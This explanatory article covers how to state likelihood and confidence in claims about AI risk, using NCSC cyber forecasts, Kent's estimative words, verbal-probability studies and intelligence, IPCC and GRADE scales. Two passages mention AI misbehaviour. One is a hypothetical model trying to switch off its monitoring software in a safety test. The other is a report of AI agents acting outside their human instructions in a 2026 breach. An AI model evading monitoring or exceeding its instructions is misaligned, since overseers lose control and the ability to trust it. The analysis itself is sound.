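# How to state and check confidence in claims about AI risk

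## What is a confidence table, and what does each column say?

A confidence table is a list of claims that gives each claim a likelihood, a rating of the evidence behind it, reasons, a date, and a written test for ruling it true or false. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and medical reviewers all use some of these parts. Writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) needs them too, because governments, companies and researchers mostly publish their judgements about what AI systems will do, or will let people do, as ordinary prose. Readers often cannot tell how probable the writer thinks an outcome is, how much the writer knows about it, or when anyone could check. To fill in a table, the writer has to answer each of these questions separately.

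### One judgement as a row

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises the country on cyber security, published a judgement of this sort on 7 May 2025. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* says the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" is "unlikely to 2027". The sentence has a probability word with a fixed meaning and something like a deadline, but turning it into a row of the table still takes some work.

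The likelihood is how probable the claim is, given as a number, a range, or a word that stands for a range. NCSC analysts take their words from the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets professional standards for British intelligence analysts. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives "unlikely" a range of roughly 25% to 35%, so the NCSC thought the attack had about a three in ten chance.

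The confidence level describes the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence behind that figure. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low, based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. The NCSC printed no rating beside this judgement, and an outsider can only partly work one out because some of the agency's information is classified. But the NCSC warned that the field "is changing fast" and that "technical surprise is likely", and that volatility makes a high rating hard to defend.

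The agency's stated reason is that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", which nearly restates the claim. A better reason appears earlier in the same assessment, where the agency judges that only highly capable states have the money, training data and expertise to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations.

A reasons column should also give the base rate, if there is one, which is how often events of the same kind have happened. The NCSC gave none here, and for a kind of attack that nobody had yet recorded, the count would be zero, which is a poor guide to a new technology. Even a base rate drawn from many recorded events can become outdated. Google's analysts counted an average of 8 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws for which no fix yet exists) a month in 2025 and 22 in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*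 (2026). A forecast for that August that used the 2025 average as its base rate would have been far too low.

Each row needs the date the analysts made the judgement and the date the period it covers ends. The NCSC gave the first date exactly, but the second is ambiguous. "To 2027" could mean up to the start or the end of that year, and a year is a long time in this field. The row below uses the end of 2027. A careful compiler would ask the agency which it meant, or enter two rows.

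The resolution criteria are the written test, source and date by which someone will rule the claim true or false. They are the hardest part of this row because an attack can be almost fully automated, as one campaign since May 2025 was. HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks* describes the campaign, which the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points per target.

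In November 2026 Google went further and reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Someone could reasonably count that as the NCSC's event, but it is doubtful that the attacks were "end-to-end" and more doubtful that they were "advanced". NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that software makers had already fixed the flaws, and that Google did not establish that the automated exploits led to the stolen data it found. In enikos.gr's *Google* (2026), a Greek news report, Google's analysts place the overall threat at a stage where AI runs several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved, and their chief analyst says that the attackers' methods are not novel.

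The same report describes the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their human instructions. No skilled attacker was in the loop because there was no human attacker. We can't tell whether this case counts, because the NCSC didn't write down a test beforehand.

The last column lists what would change the judgement. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) ask analysts to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would alter their uncertainty. One candidate is the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete alone, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a body that tests advanced models, tracks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models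 exceeded both trends. The institute calls such evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world effect, so the figures are a reason to revisit the 30% but don't supply a new number.

| Column | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Attackers carry out a fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attack | NCSC, with "carry out" in place of "development" |
| Likelihood | Unlikely (about 25–35%) | NCSC for the word, UK government for the range |
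| Confidence level | Not stated; moderate at most | Compiler's estimate, from the pace of change |
| Main reasons | Skilled people must stay in the loop; few states have the money, data and expertise | NCSC |
| Date | Judgement of 7 May 2025; deadline 31 December 2027 | NCSC; compiler's reading of "to 2027" |
| Resolution criteria | True if, by the deadline, the NCSC or an allied government's cyber agency publishes a finding that human attackers launched software which then broke into a real organisation and stole data or did damage, with no human decision after launch and with at least one zero-day. Otherwise false | Compiler |
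| What would change the judgement | Upwards: fewer human decision points per target, or faster growth in the length of cyber tasks that models complete alone. Downwards: a stall in either | Compiler, using HSToday and AISI |

Some of the compiler's choices are open to dispute. The compiler uses a zero-day as the test for "advanced", but an NCSC analyst might well have meant something else. The criteria also depend on what agencies publish rather than on what attackers do, so the claim will count as false if an attack happens but nobody detects it. Any workable test has drawbacks like these, and it is better to debate them before the deadline.

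When the evidence changes, the compiler should add a new row with a new date and keep the old one unchanged, since nobody can score a forecast that has been overwritten. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports a newer NCSC judgement, from November 2026, that criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware against UK critical infrastructure by 2028. This is a separate claim and needs its own row, because malware can use AI while people still direct the attack.

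### Why likelihood and confidence level need separate columns

Suppose an analyst gives two claims a likelihood of 50% each. The first is that a fair coin will land heads. The second is that an AI model with an untested design will try to switch off its monitoring software in its first safety test. The analyst has almost no evidence on the second claim, and writes 50% because they have no reason to lean either way.

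New evidence changes the two figures by different amounts, which can be calculated with Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in *k* out of *n* comparable trials, and every underlying rate seemed equally probable beforehand, the probability that it happens next time is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the untested AI design, *k* and *n* are both zero, so the probability is 1/2. If three models of that design are tested and all three try to switch off the monitor, the probability for the next one rises to 4/5. For a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, the formula also gives 1/2, but three more heads in a row raise the probability only to 504/1,005, or 50.1%.

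The UK government describes analytical confidence as the "soundness and stability of the foundations" under a likelihood, and the formula shows what stability means. A reader who sees only "50%" cannot tell whether the next study will change that figure much. This matters for decisions because there is little reason to fund more research on the coin, whereas a few cheap tests of the AI design could be very valuable before anyone commits to using it.

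Analysts who have only one column tend to combine probability and confidence in it. For example, an analyst whose thin evidence points to a 75% chance of an attack may write 50%, and the reader then takes a weakly supported "probably" for an even chance. It is just as easy to mistake "low confidence" for "low probability", because the phrases sound alike. But an analyst can have high confidence that an event has a 3% chance, or low confidence in an estimate of 90%.

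### Severity

Neither column measures severity, or how much harm would follow if the claim came true. In the NCSC row, an automated break-in at a small retailer and one at an electricity company would both meet the criteria, and the likelihood and confidence level would be the same in either case.

Leaving out severity can lead readers to rank risks in the wrong order. A 30% chance of losing £10 million is an expected loss of £3 million, while a 1% chance of losing £10 billion is an expected loss of £100 million. The UK government asks its analysts to weigh rival hypotheses systematically when unlikely outcomes would have a high impact. Severity can go in its own column or a separate document, as long as it doesn't affect the likelihood figure. People easily confuse the two because they use "high risk" for both likely outcomes and severe ones. A compiler who raises a figure from 5% to 20%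 because the outcome would be disastrous makes the table less accurate and hides the severity that makes a 5% chance worrying.

### Calibration, and why one outcome settles so little

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims come true. Suppose an analyst gives 30% to each of twenty claims and 80% to each of ten others. If six of the twenty and eight of the ten come true, the analyst is perfectly calibrated on this set. If twelve of the twenty come true, the 30% figures look too low. If the claims were independent and each had a 30% chance, twelve or more would come true in only about one in two hundred such sets.

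This kind of check doesn't work on a single row. Suppose the fully automated attack happens before the end of 2027. That wouldn't prove the NCSC wrong, because things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. If a rival analyst had said 5%, the attack would favour the agency's figure by 30 to 5, or six to one. If the deadline passed without an attack, that would favour the rival's figure, but only by 95 to 70, or about 1.4 to one. Either result would be some evidence about who judged better, but not proof. Only a flat 0% or 100% can be proved wrong by one outcome, and the British yardstick stops short of both.

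So the test should cover a set of claims. Even then, it assumes the claims are independent, which is hard to satisfy for AI. One large jump in model capabilities might settle a dozen cyber claims the same way in the same month, and those dozen rows would then test little more than the analyst's view of that jump.

### Which kinds of claim can be scored

Forecasts are only one kind of claim in an AI risk report. In a news story about Defence Intelligence, the UK government separates assessments that explain something that has happened from those that predict what might happen next, and analysts use the same probability words for both. AI risk writing needs finer categories, and the NCSC's assessment has examples of most of them.

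Its analysts wrote that attackers are "almost certainly already using AI" to improve existing methods. This is a claim about the present, so it was already true or false on the day of publication, and the probability expresses the analysts' uncertainty. Anyone can score it once good enough evidence comes out, though for secret activity that may take years or never happen. The row above is a forecast, which is the easiest kind of claim to score if it has a date and criteria.

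A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a condition holds. The NCSC judged that, "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations", there was a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. If defences improve substantially, the condition fails and the forecast isn't scored. This gives forecasters an incentive to attach conditions that seldom hold, since their forecasts will then seldom be tested. The condition needs resolution criteria as much as the outcome does, so someone has to say in advance how much new defence counts as a "change".

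Causal claims are harder to score. The agency expected AI to make intrusions more effective, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity of cyber threats". An analyst can count attacks and score the increase, but can't observe how many attacks there would have been without AI, so the count alone can't show that AI caused the increase. The rise in zero-day exploits that Google's analysts counted in 2026 fits the claim, but better detection or a few busy criminal groups could also raise such a count. An analyst can therefore enter the increase as its own forecast, and score the causal part only if someone names a comparison beforehand, such as one between attacks by groups that use AI tools and attacks by similar groups that don't.

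Some claims are only that something "cannot be ruled out", "could" happen, or is "a risk". For example, the NCSC's assessment states that "there is a risk" that developers will put fast releases ahead of security. This statement is compatible with every outcome and with any probability above zero, so no event can count against it. The UK government wants judgements to be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, but this one has no probability or timeframe. Such claims can still matter to a decision. When a developer says that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability in a new model, the useful information is usually that its tests failed to show the capability was absent. If the statement gives that result and names the tests and the threshold, it becomes a claim of present fact that an outside examiner can check.

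## Why do words such as "likely" fail to carry a probability?

The NCSC's "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35% only because the British government published a range for the word. Most writing about AI risk gives no such range, so each reader has to guess. Their guesses differ more than most writers expect. In the best-known case, even the people who wrote a forecast turned out to disagree about what it meant.

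### The Yugoslavia estimate

In March 1951 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sent the White House, the State Department and the armed forces a forecast of whether Soviet-bloc armies would invade Yugoslavia. Its main conclusion was that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility".

Sherman Kent sat on the board that had worked on the text. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that a few days after publication, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

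Six weeks later, the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) still used the phrase. It listed a dozen new developments, such as Bulgarian divisions along the Yugoslav border, which it said gave "added emphasis" to the "serious possibility", but it again gave no odds. An official who had read the first forecast as 30% could not tell whether to raise that estimate to 35% or to 60%.

No attack came that year, but nobody could use that to judge the forecast, because the phrase had no figure attached. If the board members had written down their numbers, the outcome would have favoured the member who put the chance of an attack at 20% over the one who put it at 80%, by four to one.

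Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the same board, tried to assign numbers to the words. They first gave eleven phrases their own odds, but saw that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five bands, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). The bands leave gaps, so a 15% chance has no word, because "almost certainly not" stops at about 12% and "probably not" starts at about 20%.

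Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a false exactness. The chart's supporters wanted it at the back of each estimate, but it never appeared there. Kesselman (2008), who studied the wording of American estimates over 58 years, found no consistent vocabulary. The most common term, with over 700 uses, was "will", which leaves no room for doubt.

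### How far apart the readings are

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark's companion article to Kent's, reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. Respondents chose percentages for 41 expressions, mostly in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most frequent one.

| Phrase | Kent's chart | Analysts' most frequent answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
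|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 87–99% | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 63–87% | 75% | 90% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | 20% | 85% |
| Possibly | No odds | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | Not allowed | 60% | 49% |

People agreed fairly well on the plain words, although a band 20 points wide is a generous test of agreement. Even so, the analysts' most common figure for "probably not" was at the bottom of Kent's band. People still disagreed about "serious possibility", with most answers between 25% and 95%. Policy officials tended to give lower figures than analysts for the same words, so they would often have taken a warning less seriously than its writers intended.

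In the 1980s, psychologists such as Ruth Beyth-Marom, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu repeatedly found in experiments that people attach very different numbers to the same phrase, and that the ranges for neighbouring phrases overlap heavily. Wallsten and his colleagues also measured how vague a word is to a single person. Their "membership function" gives each probability a score from 0, where the word does not fit at all, to 1, where it fits perfectly. For one reader, "likely" might score 0 at 40%, 0.5 at 55% and 1 at 70%. These functions are usually broad, so even someone who uses a word the same way every time may have no single number in mind.

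The spread is at least as wide in medicine. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret such terms. The average interpretation of "rare" was 10%, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 80%, and answers for "common" ranged from 10% to 100%. Some patients would therefore think a "rare" side effect more likely than others would think a "common" one. The European Commission's guidelines for drug leaflets define "rare" as between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the average interpretation is at least 100 times too high.

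*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) summarises studies in which Budescu and his colleagues tested how people interpret sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In one study, readers on average took "unlikely" to mean 44% and "likely" to mean 54%. The IPCC defines these words as below 33% and above 66%, so a gap of at least 33 points shrank to 10. These averages don't show how individual readers differed, and some of the shrinkage may come from people who answer "50%" when they don't know. But a policymaker who reads the words as 44% and 54% will see little reason to treat a "likely" claim differently from an "unlikely" one.

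### What changes the reading

Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person uses a word such as "likely" fairly consistently, but that different people mean different probabilities by it. Even the same reader attaches different probabilities to the word depending on the subject, so a writer could not solve the problem just by learning each reader's habits.

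People interpret a probability word partly by the base rate of the event it describes. When a doctor calls both a headache and a stroke "unlikely" side effects, patients may well take the stroke to be less probable because they know strokes are rarer. The word then adds little to what they already believed. Training doesn't prevent this. Wintle and colleagues cite research finding that weather forecasters, who learn set numbers for set phrases, still vary as much as other people in their interpretations when the context changes.

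The severity of an event can also change how people read a probability word. When Andreadis and colleagues pooled the studies that specified severity, people read "rare" as 14% for a mild event and 10% for a severe one, and "common" as 50% and 43%. Each figure comes from only three studies and the margins of error overlap, so the effect looks modest. It is also hard to separate from the effect of base rates, because severe events are usually rarer and people would therefore be expected to give them lower percentages. Readers of AI risk reports often have no base rate to use, so their reading may depend more on how frightening the outcome sounds, or on whether anything like it has ever happened.

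In some fields, readers' existing opinions affect how they interpret words such as "likely". In Budescu's studies, how people interpreted the sentences about climate varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues looked for a similar link between political orientation and interpretations of intelligence reports but found none. AI risk may be more like climate, since many readers have already taken a side.

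Probability words also affect which outcome readers focus on, so two writers who agree on a figure can lead readers to opposite decisions. "There is a chance" directs attention to the event happening, and "it is doubtful" directs attention to it not happening. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of helping as when its effect was described as "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

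Negative words are harder to use because their probabilities don't mirror those of their positive counterparts. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), Lichtenstein and Newman asked 188 people what numbers they attached to 41 words and phrases. "Quite likely" averaged 79%, so "quite unlikely" would average 21% if the two were symmetrical, but it averaged 11%. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found the same pattern for most pairs, except those built on "chance".

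Kent had noticed that this can weaken warnings. If an analyst thinks that a grave event has a 30% chance and writes that it is "improbable", the reader may well drop it from their plans. "About a three in ten chance" gives the same estimate and is much less reassuring. The NCSC's "unlikely" for fully automated attacks has the same weakness as "improbable".

Writers' phrasing can add a further gap between what they mean and what readers understand. Andreadis and colleagues cite a study in which polite speakers generally described a risk as smaller than blunt speakers did. Other writers pile up hedges, as in "we believe it is likely", usually just to sound modest. Kent's chart put both "we believe" and "likely" at about 75%, and he pointed out that a reader who took each as a separate probability would multiply them and get 56%. Few writers notice these gaps, because a word feels clear to the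 person who chose it. Professionals who try to predict how much their colleagues' readings vary tend to guess too narrow a range.

### Why "may", "could" and "cannot rule out" are almost never false

Kent asked his readers to imagine ten horses at the start of a race. Any of them could win, even one with three legs, so "it may win" is true of every horse, including the nine that go on to lose.

The NCSC's "there is a risk" means only that the probability is above zero, so two forecasters who put the chance at 1% and 99% can both agree with it. "We cannot rule it out" is even harder to prove wrong, because it describes the writer's evidence rather than the event. The less a team knows, the more easily it can write this truthfully, since a team that has run no tests can rule out almost nothing.

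Many readers nevertheless take such words as a figure. In Wark's survey, the most frequent answer for "may", "might", "could" and "possibly" was 50%, but he recorded a range as its midpoint, so someone who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10% to 90% counted as a 50%. In the medical studies, the average reading of "possible" was 43%, which suggests that many people do hear something near an even chance, even though the writer has said only that the probability is above zero. The writer can then claim to have warned everyone if the event happens, and to have never predicted it if it doesn't.

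"Could" is also ambiguous because it can refer to an ability or to a likelihood, a problem Kent saw in sentences about Soviet radar. "The model could help a novice make a pathogen" might mean that the model has the necessary knowledge, which testers can examine now, or that some novice will perhaps use it that way, which depends on access, safeguards and motive. A compiler should record these as two claims.

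Kent still wanted to keep "possible" for important events that can be neither ruled out nor given odds. He thought that the word alone, without "serious" or "distinct" in front of it, would alert readers to make contingency plans, but only if analysts didn't dull their attention with trivial possibilities. This rule lets analysts admit ignorance, but nobody can score a table entry that says only "possible", and experts disagree over whether such risks should be given a number anyway.

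### The case for words

People who state risks tend to prefer words. In surveys that Andreadis and colleagues cite, only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists routinely used numbers when they discussed screening tests, and family doctors used numbers or charts in 27% of the visits where they described heart risk. In 10 of 12 samples in the same review, a majority of patients preferred numbers, either alone or with words, though doctors may believe that patients want words. Many of these preferences came from hypothetical scenarios, and people with weaker numerical skills may feel differently, but the results give little support for leaving out the numbers.

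Many writers avoid numbers because a number can suggest false precision. "30%" looks like the result of a calculation even when an analyst arrived at it by talking to three colleagues. This is a better reason for vague language than the one Kent suspected, which was to avoid responsibility for a difficult estimate. Kent's poets also argued that many readers take only a general impression from a text and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer states it.

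The objection about precision applies much more strongly to a bare "31.7%" than to "25–35%". A range shows how imprecise the estimate is, while a word leaves the reader to guess. Whether the difference between, say, 30% and 35% is informative is a separate question.

Some practical evidence also suggests that the worry fades. From 2004 to 2011, Barnes, who ran an intelligence unit in Canada, had its reports give a score out of ten beside each probability word. Wintle and colleagues write that his staff resisted at first, partly because percentages might look scientific. Barnes reported that they got used to the numbers and paid closer attention to their judgements, but he was describing his own scheme and had no comparison group.

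Stating a probability as a number does not improve the judgment behind it. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that people's intuitive numerical probabilities are poorly calibrated and show overconfidence when compared with what happened. Researchers could find this out only because people had given numbers. An analyst who always writes "may well" could be just as overconfident, but nobody could show it, because the phrase gives no definite probability to compare with outcomes.

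Words can also convey things that a number leaves out. *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* reports three studies of automatic associations, in which people linked probability words with uncertainty that can still change and numbers with uncertainty that is fixed. A reader might therefore take "30%" as more settled than the analyst intended. This is one reason for a table to give dates and list what would change the judgement.

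A writer can also keep the words and make them more exact. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) proposed that each analyst choose a small personal vocabulary and scale it numerically in advance. Someone could then score the analyst's words. Readers would benefit only if they saw the scale too, and a committee of ten would need ten scales or a shared one.

### Printing the word and the range together

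Many organisations define words such as "likely" in a table at the front or back of a report, but few readers look at it. In one of Budescu's climate experiments, people could click through to the IPCC's definitions and did so about one time in eight. Their readings were consistent with the definitions 27% of the time, compared with 40% for people who saw the probability range in brackets beside the word. In another of his experiments, a separate table did no better than giving no definitions (19% against 21%), while readings were consistent 30% of the time when the range was in brackets.

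Wintle and colleagues ran a larger test of the same idea with 924 members of the public, a little over half of them Australian. Everyone read eight sentences from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. The other groups could open a table of official ranges, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets. Participants then gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the authors had in mind.

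The main measure was overlap, the part shared by the reader's range and the official range divided by the full span of both. If a reader answers 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, or 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the table, 40% with the hover text and 66% with brackets. Only about half of the people who had a table or hover text reported or recorded any use of it.

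Overlap is a harsh measure because it penalises precise answers. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–65% is entirely inside the official range of 55–80% but scores only 20%. A more lenient measure is the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range, which was 59% when readers saw only the word and 82% when the range was printed in brackets beside it. So words alone partly worked, and almost a fifth of best estimates fell outside the range even when readers could see it. No group saw a number without a word, so the experiment can't show whether adding the word helps or harms.

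The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, who compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". Earlier research had found that people often associate "unlikely" with outcomes that never occur. The two versions that began with "unlikely" pushed answers towards the extreme end of the possible outcomes or beyond it. With "20% chance" alone, answers mostly fell below the correct one, while with "20% chance (unlikely)" they fell fairly evenly on both sides. Readers seem to give most weight to whatever comes first, so "25–35% (unlikely)" should work better than "unlikely (25–35%)".

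The form of the range matters too. Harris and colleagues, cited by Wintle and colleagues, found that people's readings were drawn less towards 50% when the text gave both ends of the range ("0–33%") than when it gave only one ("below 33%").

### Language models as writers of probability words

Writers increasingly use language models to draft and summarise risk reports, so a model may now choose the probability word or interpret someone else's. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models choose such words. It used 100 artificial forecasts, each with a most probable value from 5% to 95% and a notional sample size from 50 to 950. The sample size set how tightly the forecast clustered around its most probable value. A model saw 100 numbers drawn from the forecast and had to pick one of seven likelihood phrases, such as "very likely", and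 one of seven certainty phrases, such as "somewhat uncertain". The sample size plays much the same part as the thousand tosses behind the fair coin, so the experiment roughly tested whether models can state both a likelihood and a confidence level.

The models usually gave the same answer to the same question, but they often used a weaker word for a higher probability. They did considerably worse on certainty than on likelihood. The subject of the forecast, whether cancer, floods or a restaurant recommendation, could also affect their performance. When the models were given the exact value and sample size, the subject mattered less but the words were still out of order, which suggests that the models erred in choosing words rather than in arithmetic.

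The researchers call their measure calibration, but it mainly checks whether stronger words go with higher probabilities and never compares a probability with an outcome. A model that wrote "very likely" for 60% and "virtually certain" for 80% would get the order right but still mislead most readers. Six of the nine models were small open models, and the most advanced was GPT-5.4, so newer systems may do better.

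A model's statements about its own certainty have a similar problem. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They scored how decisive each step sounded and compared this with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. For one estimate, they regenerated the step ten times and counted how often the new versions agreed with it. The wording did not reliably match the estimated confidence, and prompts that asked for more faithful wording largely failed to fix this. The three estimates often disagreed with one another, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain.

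One of their comparisons needs no estimate of the model's internal confidence. QwQ-32B answered 87% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems correctly, but only 11% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its wording scored 0.75 for decisiveness on the first set and 0.55 on the second, a much smaller drop than the one in accuracy. The decisiveness scores describe the reasoning steps rather than the final answers, and a correct step can still precede a wrong answer.

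AI risk reports raise an extra concern because they are full of severe scenarios. Jackson and colleagues (2025), cited by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A model summarising a risk report might turn "25–35%" into "unlikely" and then "unlikely" into "improbable", but neither of the 2026 experiments asked a model to summarise such a report. An editor can guard against this by having the model copy the source's figure next to every probability word, then checking each figure against the original.

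## Which scales separate likelihood from confidence?

Printing "25–35%" beside "unlikely" shows readers how probable the writer thinks a claim is, but not how strong the evidence behind it is. Four well-known systems rate the evidence separately: one used by British intelligence analysts, one by American intelligence analysts, one by the IPCC for climate science, and GRADE, used by medical reviewers. They differ in how they divide up the probabilities and define "confidence", so the same claim can get quite different ratings under each.

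### The likelihood scales

The NCSC's "unlikely" comes from the British yardstick. American analysts have a similar list in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues to all US intelligence agencies. The directive offers two sets of words for the same seven probability ranges, and analysts who mix the sets have to add a disclaimer. The climate scale comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

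| UK yardstick | US Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
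| Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

A British analyst would call a 40% chance a "realistic possibility", an American analyst would call it "unlikely", and a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Anyone who copies a probability term from one field into a table about AI should therefore include the percentage range that field assigns to it.

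The British scale has gaps between its ranges. An analyst who thinks an event has a 22% chance must round to 20% or 25%, which does little harm because the limits are only approximate. The gap between "realistic possibility", which stops short of 50%, and "likely", which starts at about 55%, matters more because it leaves no word for an even chance. The gaps do keep the ranges of neighbouring words separate. The UK government prefers words to percentages because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data.

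The IPCC's ranges overlap instead, so everything "very likely" is also "likely". This suits an author who knows only that a probability is at least two thirds, but it makes excessive caution hard to detect. Suppose an author calls twenty independent claims "likely" and all twenty come true. That record is faultless on the IPCC's scale, where "likely" goes up to 100%, but it would be suspicious on the British scale, because twenty claims with a 75% chance each would all come true only about once in 300 sets.

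All three scales have seven steps, while Kent's has five. Mastrandrea and colleagues also allow three extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. For AI risk, the bottom of the scale matters more than the number of steps. A British analyst would use "remote chance" for both a 4% and a 0.04% chance of a catastrophe, though the expected harm differs by a factor of a hundred. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 0.04%. The IPCC has a separate term for anything below 1%, but that term covers both one in 200 and one in a million. A compiler should write such small probabilities as numbers.

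### How each system rates the evidence

British analysts use a standard evaluation tool to rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. They also briefly state where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would increase their confidence. This statement is often more useful than the rating. For example, a reader who sees "Low confidence, because we have seen no test of the model outside the company" knows to ask for such a test.

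American analysts must also explain the basis of their confidence, but ODNI did not define the levels in the directive. A critique written in 2019 and released five years later (National Intelligence University, 2024) found that most agencies had settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first, and some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. According to the critique, most reports appear to default to "moderate", which makes the rating almost useless to a reader.

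IPCC authors first rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a confidence level from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement should go with higher confidence, but the relationship is deliberately loose, so two teams could give different levels to the same combination. Mastrandrea and colleagues do set rules for what authors should report.

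| Evidence and agreement | What the authors report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A confidence level or a probability |
| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | A confidence level or a probability if possible; otherwise the two terms, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement" |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | The two terms only |

Three of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement, including medium for both, have no specific rule. Authors also have to judge agreement carefully, since experts may agree only because they have all read the same three papers. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they consider evidence most robust when several independent lines of it support the same conclusion.

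The IPCC's ratings cluster in the middle. ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) reports a count of the terms used in IPCC chapters and summaries. The average confidence was medium, and the categories of greatest and least certainty never reached 8%. The article treats this as excessive caution. That may be right, but the IPCC's guidance would produce some of this pattern anyway. It lets authors state findings with overwhelming evidence as plain facts, which removes them from the count, and asks them to keep "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern.

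The NCSC's assessment uses "almost certainly" in five of its six key judgements. One of them is that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI. A writer can justify the highest term on any likelihood scale by making the claim broad enough, and it is hard to imagine how this one could turn out false.

### GRADE

Medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain they are that a treatment's true effect is close to the estimate from the available studies. They rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only record what happened to people who did or didn't get the treatment, usually starts at low. Reviewers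 then lower or raise the rating for eight standard reasons.

| Reason | Direction | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as many patients dropping out |
| Inconsistency | Down | Results that differ between studies with no good explanation |
| Indirectness | Down | Patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question |
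| Imprecision | Down | Too few patients or events, so that the estimate has a wide margin of error |
| Publication bias | Down | Signs that unfavourable studies never appeared in print |
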